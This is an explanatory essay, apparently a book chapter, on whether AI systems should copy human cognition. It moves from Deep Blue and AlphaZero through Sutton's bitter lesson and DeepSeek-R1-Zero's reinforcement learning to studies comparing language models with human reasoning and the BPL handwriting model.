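Searching faster was now an obvious way for programmers to improve their programs. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, about a thousand times faster. The result was Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chess chips. Garry Kasparov beat it in 1996. In the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three.

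The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that this match was a victory for both raw calculation and human knowledge, though many people treat it as a victory of the first over the second. Deep Blue judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts. For example, a rook is usually worth more on a column of the board with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's designers added a rule that gave the rook about half the value of a clear column if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. They considered this rule critical in the second game against Kasparov. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, list its chips, its search, its complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success.

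So Deep Blue's designers did copy experts' beliefs about good positions, which grandmasters could explain and the programmers could test by playing games. They didn't copy how experts choose which moves to think about, and Berliner's experience suggests that this knowledge was much harder to write down.

### McCarthy's fruit flies

McCarthy was unhappy with how computers had come to win at chess. Researchers used to call chess the fruit fly of AI because they hoped to learn about intelligence from it, as geneticists had learned about heredity from flies. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, which would have produced mostly fast flies and some science.

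McCarthy named three human abilities that he thought programs would need for harder problems. The first is selecting which moves to consider. The second is reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program rejected moves that resembled ones it had found to be bad elsewhere, unless something important had changed. Programmers dropped this idea too, and their programs then spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. The third is dividing a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and thinking about each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

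The complaint is fair if the purpose is to understand thought, but it doesn't count against full-width search as a way to win. DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, also saw scientific value in Deep Blue, because anyone with a more complicated method now had a simple method to outperform. Pioneer's developers never tried to meet that demanding standard.

McCarthy also predicted that a Go program would have to select which moves to examine, because a player may have up to 361 to choose from, too many to examine them all. He said it would also have to divide the board into parts, which nobody knew how to make computers do well. He was right about selection. Go programs reached the top level of play by selecting moves, but nobody wrote down how they should do it or gave them a procedure for dividing the board.

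### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Google DeepMind first trained a neural network for AlphaGo to predict the moves of good players, using nearly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. Of the four ways to copy a trip to the airport, this is like copying outputs, since the designers didn't need to know why a player had chosen a move. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and used its networks to guide a search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

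AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, its designers also trained a version of its network on human moves. This version remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

In 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, has one neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each move, and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats a short cycle:

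1. The program plays out many possible continuations in a simulated game. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that it has rarely tried.
2. How often it tried each move gives it a new set of probabilities, *π*. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because they come from looking ahead.
3. It picks a move using *π* and continues until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1.
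4. It adjusts the network to reduce `(z − v)² − π · log p`, plus a small penalty on large connection strengths. The first part is smaller when the network predicts the result well, and the second when its first guess is closer to what the search preferred.

For example, if the network estimated 0.2 in a game it went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. An estimate of 0.9 would have given 0.01. Each improvement to the network gives the next search a better starting point, and that search then gives the network something better to learn from.

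| Program | What people supplied about good play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | About 8,000 features and a database of grandmaster games | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaGo | Nearly 30 million positions from human games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Beat the AlphaGo that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
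| AlphaZero, Go | None | Beat AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training, 60–40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were conventional champion programs. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had played with too little memory and a fixed minute per move. In a longer match under more normal conditions, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6.

In chess, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. In shogi, Elmo examined 35 million and AlphaZero 40,000. AlphaZero beat both programs, although they examined about 875 times as many positions. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's approach arguably more "human-like" and trace it to Shannon. Programmers had abandoned selective search because they couldn't describe which moves deserved attention, but it worked once a network could learn this.

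A grandmaster examines perhaps two positions a second, so AlphaZero's search was human-like only in comparison with Stockfish's. But Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the openings people play most often, and played them frequently during training. People had found many of the right moves over the centuries, but they hadn't found a way to write down how they recognised them.

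A program that learns without human games can also have odd weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that uses AlphaZero's general approach, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. He slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a plan that most human players would notice. McCarthy might have taken this as support for his view, since seeing a threatened group as one unit is part of what he meant by dividing up the board.

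### Speech recognition

People tried the same two approaches to speech recognition. In the 1970s the US defence research agency, DARPA, sponsored a competition between systems. According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), many entrants used what people knew about words, speech sounds and the shape of the vocal tract, while others used statistics and much more computation, and the statistical methods won.

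Their main tool was the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a chain of states that the program can't observe, such as the parts of a spoken sound, and each state produces certain measurements with a certain probability. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then looks for the words *W* that maximize `P(sound | W) × P(W)`. The first factor is how well the words fit the recording, and the second is how likely anyone is to say them. "I scream" and "ice cream" may fit a recording equally well, but "ice cream" is far more likely after "a bowl of". The method requires no theory of how a listener understands a sentence.

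Sutton's account is slightly oversimplified. The best performer at the end of the DARPA project in 1976 was Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, which searched a single large network of possible sentences. Its builders had put handwritten pronunciations and grammar rules into that network, so, like Deep Blue, it combined human knowledge with search. Later systems needed less and less of this knowledge. Modern neural networks can learn directly from recordings and transcripts, and they recognise speech much better than earlier systems.

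### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton argues from these cases and from computer vision that AI researchers often build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. But the program stops improving, and the added knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who use search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

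He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys almost three times as much computation by the end of a three-year project, and a clever handwritten rule may well be worth more than that. After twenty years, the money buys about a thousand times as much, while the rule is worth no more than it was at the start. So writing rules may be sensible for each project but a poor choice over a researcher's whole career.

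He also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks designers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents, and should build only methods that a machine can use to discover such things. This goes further than the argument from price, because it would apply even if computers stopped getting cheaper. Cyc, whose builders never ran out of facts to add, fits this claim well, as does Pioneer.

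Sutton repeated the argument in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he wants to design a mind that contains nothing specific to the world and learns everything from experience. The Tech describes language models as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample, since they use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge. Sutton said it remains to be seen whether an opposing approach will replace them. His own proposal, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), is an agent that sets itself problems, learns ways of acting that solve them, and learns what each one leads to. He thought the core might fit in about five pages of code. He couldn't show a large working example, because neural networks still don't reliably learn new things without forgetting old ones or losing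 the ability to learn.

Sutton supports OaK partly with a video of a baby trying out one toy after another. He also called the idea an insight into "what our mental life is like", because people set themselves problems such as learning to ride a bike. This is self-observation, and his 2019 essay warned against "building in how we think we think". He can reply that he is copying how people learn and leaving out what they have learned. That distinction is reasonable, but it means designers can follow his lesson and still take ideas from human cognition, even from the parts that people notice in themselves.

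### Where the human work went

Brooks shares Sutton's low opinion of building intelligence from a description of human reasoning, but within days he replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. The networks that label photographs work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training method and prepare the examples, which Brooks considers as much a way of building in knowledge as writing it down directly. He thought some networks needed more built-in knowledge. One had misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, which a person wouldn't do, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

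AlphaZero's designers chose the form of the network and the method of search, and they used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games, but none of this came from studying how masters think about chess. They also removed knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had used, that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, and AlphaZero still won its match against AlphaGo Zero. Brooks is right that machines which learn need a great deal of human design, but chess programmers had tried imitating human experts, and other kinds of design worked best.

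Another difficulty, according to Nielsen, is that Sutton expects general methods to win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, someone who followed Sutton's advice then would have lost the match, even though the advice was right in the long run. The word "ultimately" also makes Sutton's lesson hard to refute, since one can always say that a successful handwritten program hasn't been beaten yet. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, for example.

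He also quotes physicists and AI researchers who found that building in knowledge was essential. Some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary neural networks but become manageable when the designer builds in the symmetries of physical laws. Danilo Rezende, of DeepMind, suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Rezende's version explains the cases better than Sutton's. A physicist can state a symmetry exactly, and it holds everywhere. Botvinnik had a much better sense of which moves mattered than any amateur, but he couldn't state it exactly, and his approximations had exceptions that only a search could find.

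### From board games to AGI

Chess, Go and shogi have exact rules, and a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for. AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games to beat Stockfish, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, a 2025 paper that looks for ways to need fewer. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero had the experience of about 240 such lifetimes. A program that learns to get people to the airport has no complete list of legal moves, and nobody will let it fail a million times while it learns. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, weakened the objection about rules by learning for itself how each game worked, including 57 Atari video games, but it could also practise as often as its designers liked.

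Human knowledge is more useful where practice is slow or expensive, and a designer might do well to copy some of it in those cases. The designer doesn't have to write it down by hand. AlphaGo got a good start by learning from human moves that nobody had explained, and this method needs only a record of what the experts did.

Pioneer's failure is evidence against plans to write down human thinking on a larger scale. Chess has only 64 squares and six kinds of piece, and Botvinnik had more than twenty years, his own expertise and a staff. Everyday reasoning is far less clearly defined. A defender of these plans can answer that chess skill is mostly recognition, which people can't report, and that the deliberate reasoning behind science is easier to describe. BACON gives this answer some support, but only for the step after someone had decided what to measure.

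These programs also leave open whether Sutton's methods are enough for AGI. In January 1997 no machine had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match, and today, as Kasparov has noted, a chess app on a phone can be stronger than Deep Blue. But the machines that came from this progress only play games. AlphaZero's designers used the same method for three games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A person who plays chess can learn the rules of Go in a few minutes and play a weak but sensible game the same evening.

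## Language models trained on human writing

Unlike AlphaZero, a large language model can use a single network for many tasks, such as explaining the rules of Go, helping with a tax return and planning a trip to the airport. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models with further training. Their developers trained them on an enormous amount of text by people who were reasoning, without ever writing down how people reason, and the models now produce text that reads much like human reasoning. Perhaps the old plan of copying high-level human cognition worked after all, with millions of writers supplying the description of human thought that a few programmers couldn't.

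### What a model learns by predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its penalty is `−log p`, and training adjusts the network's connections to reduce these penalties. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty does not depend on how the writer arrived at the word, so this training copies outputs, the first of the four ways to copy a trip to the airport.

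Some outputs, though, are hard to copy without a mechanism for producing them. Suppose that in a story Ann's flight leaves at nine, she wants two hours at the airport and the drive takes fifty minutes, "so she left home at". A model that has seen this exact passage can repeat "ten past six". On versions it hasn't seen, it can keep its penalty low only by doing something equivalent to subtraction. The penalty is the same whether it subtracts as Ann would or uses a method that schools don't teach, like the two parallel routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

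In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. The researchers could work out from the model's internal activity which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a board on which one piece had changed colour, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. Learning to predict the next move had led the model to keep track of a board that never appeared in its training text. People who play Othello also keep track of the board, but the experiment doesn't show that the model does it in the same way.

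A model trained on worked solutions learns to write out the kind of reasoning steps that people write. These steps can help it, because each one becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. This comes close to what McCarthy wanted to program, but the network must also find its own way to do what the writers left out, such as noticing which facts matter.

Some critics argue that training on human writing can produce only an imitation of language. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model's answer as a random walk from token to token, made without forming beliefs or having a model of the world. They list seven differences between this process and human judgment, including people's senses, motivation and ability to monitor their own errors. For example, a person in the room would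 hear "say that again and see what happens" as a threat, while a model with only the transcript might treat it as neutral.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that similar answers can come from very different processes, which is also Marr's point about loose coupling. But calling a language model a random walk describes only its outputs. AlphaGo's first network also treated expert players' moves as draws from a probability distribution, which doesn't show whether the players pictured the board. Li and colleagues examined the internals of their Othello model, which produced the probabilities, and found a representation of the board.

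### Whose knowledge the models use

Anna Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that language models may show the opposite of Sutton's bitter lesson about the power of computation, though many people take them as proof of it. Sutton was writing about the knowledge that researchers build into their systems, which leaves a large loophole for the knowledge in the training data. A chess program can generate its own games, but a language model needs text that somebody has written. Rogers doesn't think text from other models removes this need, because those models depend on human writing too.

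She also points out that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers the common cases without anyone having to define them, but it always misses some rare cases, and developers don't know which ones.

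Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of his lesson that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to more general ones. He thinks a language model that mimics what people say learns to predict people, who have a model of the world, but doesn't acquire such a model itself.

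Patel suggested that imitation might still be a good start, because a model that has learned to approach problems in reasonable ways will get some answers right and can then improve by trial and error. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that in predicting text there is no right thing to say. But he made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof and doesn't have to learn how the physical world behaves.

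The amount of human work that goes into training data has grown since the first language models. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains much of the improvement usually credited to better algorithms. He notes that the language model Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. AI companies pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. Millidge calls this a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", though the experts now supply worked examples instead of rules.

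Replacing rules with examples makes a big difference because, as the soybean study suggests, examples can contain knowledge that an expert couldn't put into a rule. But Millidge is right that this is expensive and would take a very long time to extend to every human skill. In August 2025 he took the need for so much expert work as a sign that the models still lacked the core of learning that AGI would require. He admitted that he had little detailed evidence about the role of data, and proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same amount of computation, to see whether the change in design or the change in data matters more.

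Even training by trial and error takes human work. According to Epoch AI, a developer needs tasks, a set of actions the model can take, and a grader that scores the attempts. Managing the growing number of people who build these tasks has become one of the hard parts. These people decide what counts as success but usually leave the model to find out how to achieve it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-documented attempt to get a language model to reason without showing it how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the hypothesis behind it, that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. Developers usually train a model on human solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped that stage, partly because people's written solutions often leave out where they checked their work or changed their minds.

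They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. For each question, such as a competition problem in mathematics, training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program gave a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. It didn't judge the reasoning.
3. The program compared each response's reward *r* with the rest of the group by computing `A = (r − mean) / standard deviation`.
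4. The training procedure made the tokens in responses with a positive *A* more likely, and those in responses with a negative *A* less likely. It also limited how far the model could move at once.

Suppose all 16 responses use the right format and 4 have the right answer. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets a normalized score of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

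DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% with self-consistency decoding, in which the model answers each question several times and gives its most common answer. Both scores are well above the human contestants' average.

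The responses also grew longer during training, although nobody had asked for that. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. An intermediate version stopped while solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps.

AlphaGo Zero, which R1-Zero's name recalls, began with random play, whereas R1-Zero began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. People write "wait" when they notice a mistake, and the text surely included many examples of this. DeepSeek removed the collection of approved human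 solutions, but the model had already been trained on human reasoning. This approach worked in mathematics, and it is very close to what Patel proposed and Sutton rejected.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a better product, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a natural conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in that style. Training on these examples made the next version more likely to write "I", where R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The researchers warn that this vivid style reflects their own engineering and doesn't show that the model had acquired human-like intelligence. A model's chain of thought may therefore sound human partly because its training examples were edited to sound that way.

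After the first round of training for a friendlier style, accuracy on AIME fell to 59.0%. It recovered to 79.8% in the finished model, R1, after more reinforcement learning and other training. Accuracy on a Chinese mathematics competition never fully recovered. R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. These results only weakly support the hypothesis that human patterns hurt performance. The rewritten examples were R1-Zero's own solutions in different words, *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the first drop to the small number of examples, and the finished model had also been trained for general conversation.

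### New reasoning or better choices?

Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model new ways to reason or gets it to use reasoning it had already learned from text. If it only does the latter, the steps that the best reasoning models use still come from human writing.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the original model's. The two differed at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

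About a third of the gain came from a single word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues forced the original model to begin the same way, with no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain, so that part depends on making the right choice at the right moment.

These results suggest that the original model could already carry out most of the steps. But the share of borrowed tokens, 4%, doesn't measure their share of the reasoning, because each one changes everything after it. The mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the original model's. A weak chess player would also play much better if they could ask a master about the two or three critical moves in each game, but that wouldn't show that the master knew only slightly more.

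*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the other view, that the training creates abilities the original model lacked. It argues that a model first improves at small subtasks it can already solve, and then combines them into long chains of reasoning that were absent before. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time, which is in practice a new ability even though none of the steps is new.

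The two views therefore differ less than they seem to. Human writing probably supplied most of the steps, and the model learned from practice when to use them. People also learn a lot of mathematics this way.

### A proof about factorials

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct. Proof-checking languages such as Lean avoid this problem by requiring every step to be written in a form a computer can check. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. The result was a proof in Lean, which Nat Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics.

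The proof reduces the question to one about the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, which can be handled one prime number at a time. It uses a nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer, which states that a prime *p* divides this number exactly as many times as there are carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, there are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6. In base 2, adding 3 to itself is 11 + 11, which involves two carries, and 20 is divisible by 2 twice. The rest of the proof is a counting argument that some *m* produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

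A mathematician could easily have written this proof. Sothanaphan notes that its strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Deep Blue, by contrast, relied on examining far more chess positions than any person could. AI systems have since proved much harder conjectures, and computers have checked many of those proofs in the same way.

However, a finished proof shows little about how it was found. Mathematicians remove their failed attempts before they publish, and a Lean proof doesn't record any either. The method in the proof is human in style, as expected from systems that learned mathematics by reading it, but the systems may not have searched for it the way a human would. These proofs do refute the claim that a machine can do creative mathematics only if somebody first writes down how mathematicians think, but they don't show that a machine could have done it without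 learning from what mathematicians have written.

### Do models respond as people do?

If language models had copied the way people think, they should also make the same mistakes as people and hesitate where people do. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model built to behave as people do. They trained one of Meta's Llama models further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in words. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than the models psychologists had designed for that task.

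Critics replied that Centaur predicts people without working as they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually recall about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the descriptions of some tasks or replaced them with misleading instructions, and in some cases Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the psychologists' models did. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, which real participants couldn't have used in place of the instructions. These tests show that although Centaur copies people's outputs very well, this guarantees little about whether it produces them the way people do.

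In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 ordinary language models on a much broader set of questions. They converted 258 experiments on common sense, from 100 published papers, into a standard format that both people and models could respond to. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame a person deserves when several people contributed to an accident. For each experiment, they compared the average human responses with each model's using R², the squared correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly.

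| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| One half of the human participants against the other half, adjusted for sample size | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues considered whether the models differed from people only because they were better at the tasks. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people got 79% right on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73%. That is no sign of superhuman ability, though the sample is small. They also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers had an average R² of 0.84 with the original participants' answers, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. Unreliable data therefore can't explain most of the gap between Gemini's answers and people's.

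Larger models resembled people more, but over the study's two years, resemblance rose much more slowly than scores in mathematics, science and programming. If models were becoming more capable mainly by becoming better copies of people, we would expect resemblance and scores to have risen together. Wu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming improved faster because a computer can check the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. That fits R1-Zero's history well. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

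Averages over many people could also hide whether a model can think like one particular person. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers. They asked models to write out how a given researcher would approach a problem in a field new to that researcher. Because the field was new, a model couldn't do well by repeating the researcher's favourite methods. The responses were compared with what the researcher had actually written, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5.

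Giving a model the researcher's earlier papers hardly helped. The models were scored on whether they framed the problem as the researcher usually does. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without the papers and 3.02 with them, and Qwen 3 scored 3.51 either way. Both models scored lower, at 2.74 and 3.28, when given a different researcher's papers. They improved clearly, to 3.55 and 4.07, only when given the same researcher's other papers on the new topic, which made imitation easy.

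This suggests that the models picked up what researchers had said about a subject more easily than how they think. But Gu and colleagues based their account of each researcher's thinking on the introductions to published papers, which authors write after the work is done, to persuade readers that it was sensible. Nisbett and Wilson would not have accepted these introductions as a record of anyone's reasoning. It also isn't clear how well another person would have done on the same test.

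These comparisons show that language models are poor examples of human-like AI, even though they learned from human writing. The models have copied much of what people write when reasoning. Their developers then made them better at mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which didn't require the models to become more like people.

### A proof that copying behaviour is intractable

Some cognitive scientists think that no amount of human data could produce a true copy of human cognition. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like or human-level cognition from examples is intractable. Intractable here means that a solution may exist, but no method can find it in a reasonable time once situations become complex.

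They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation *s* and what a person did in it. She wants a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves acceptably in new situations. van Rooij and colleagues make her job look easy. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and they assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The program need only satisfy this condition:

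`Pr[A(s) is acceptable] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)`

Here *A(s)* is what the program does, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking an acceptable behaviour at random, and *ε(n)* is a small margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as the length *n* of the situation's description grows. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

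The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of *n* binary digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. This is hard because a simple rule can produce labels that look random, as a good cipher does. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable.

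Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best of these programs clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys", which seem human-like only until somebody tests them carefully enough.

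The standard is so low that any machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work should meet it. So if the proof were sound, it would count against achieving human-level AI by this route, as well as human-like AI.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the proof is flawed because it needs Dr Ingenia's method to work on any labelled strings, including ones that no person would ever produce, even though the examples are supposed to come from human behaviour. The proof therefore establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades. With the names changed, the same proof would show that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is a very easy task.

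Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such structure, as image-labelling networks do, even though the same method would fail on arbitrary data. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn.

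Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the argument, which is that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, and a learner who saw only the messages and the results might never work out the rule. He replies that people have limited memories and often do such work with pen and paper, and that the learner's task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Language models have had this advantage because people have published a great deal of their working along with their answers.

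## Building parts of human cognition into learning systems

Guerzhoy's answer to the intractability proof relied on inductive bias. People evidently start with some very good assumptions, whatever their source. A designer could therefore copy a few features of human thought and let the machine learn the rest, a middle course between Botvinnik's approach and AlphaZero's. Supporters argue mainly that humans learn from far fewer examples than most machines do, and that a machine that reasons as people do should be easier to check and to keep within limits.

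### What a two-month-old expects

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, make the fullest case for the first reason. They distinguish recognising patterns from building models of the world, and think human learning is mainly the second. Their main ingredients for a machine that learns as people do are:

- Intuitive physics. By two months, infants expect objects to go on existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other.
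- Intuitive psychology. Infants expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.
- Causal models, which represent how something came about and so let a learner work out what would happen if part of it changed.
- Compositionality, the ability to build new ideas by combining familiar parts.

They also include learning to learn, which means using experience of earlier tasks to pick up a new one faster.

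One of their examples shows why a model might be better than a list of patterns. If one person blocks another's way to a box, the first seems to be hindering the second. But if the box contains something harmful that the second person doesn't know about, the first is helping. A system that had only learned to associate blocking with hostility would need another rule for this case, and more for other variations. A system that represents goals and beliefs can work out each case from the same few concepts.

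Much of this list isn't high-level cognition. Psychologists learned what infants understand about physics by running experiments, so Lake and colleagues did not have to rely on introspection, and the evidence that people misreport their own thinking mostly doesn't apply to their work. They also note that humans partly share such early abilities with other animals, so the charge of human exceptionalism mostly doesn't apply either.

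### Recognising a letter from one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that puts some of these ideas to work on handwritten characters. It treats a character as a short program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes, their order and how they join. BPL scores each possible explanation of an image by multiplying three probabilities:

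`P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)`

The first is higher for strokes and joins that are common in the alphabets it was trained on. The second allows for differences between people's handwriting, and the third for how the ink ends up on the page.

Suppose BPL is given one example of an unfamiliar letter and has to find the same letter among 20 candidates in someone else's handwriting. It searches for drawing programs that explain the images well and picks the candidate that most plausibly shares a program with the example. Two versions of a letter can look quite different and still come from nearly the same pen movements.

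*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compares error rates on this task after different amounts of background training. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Simple neural network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Network trained to learn from single examples | 13.7% | About 30% |

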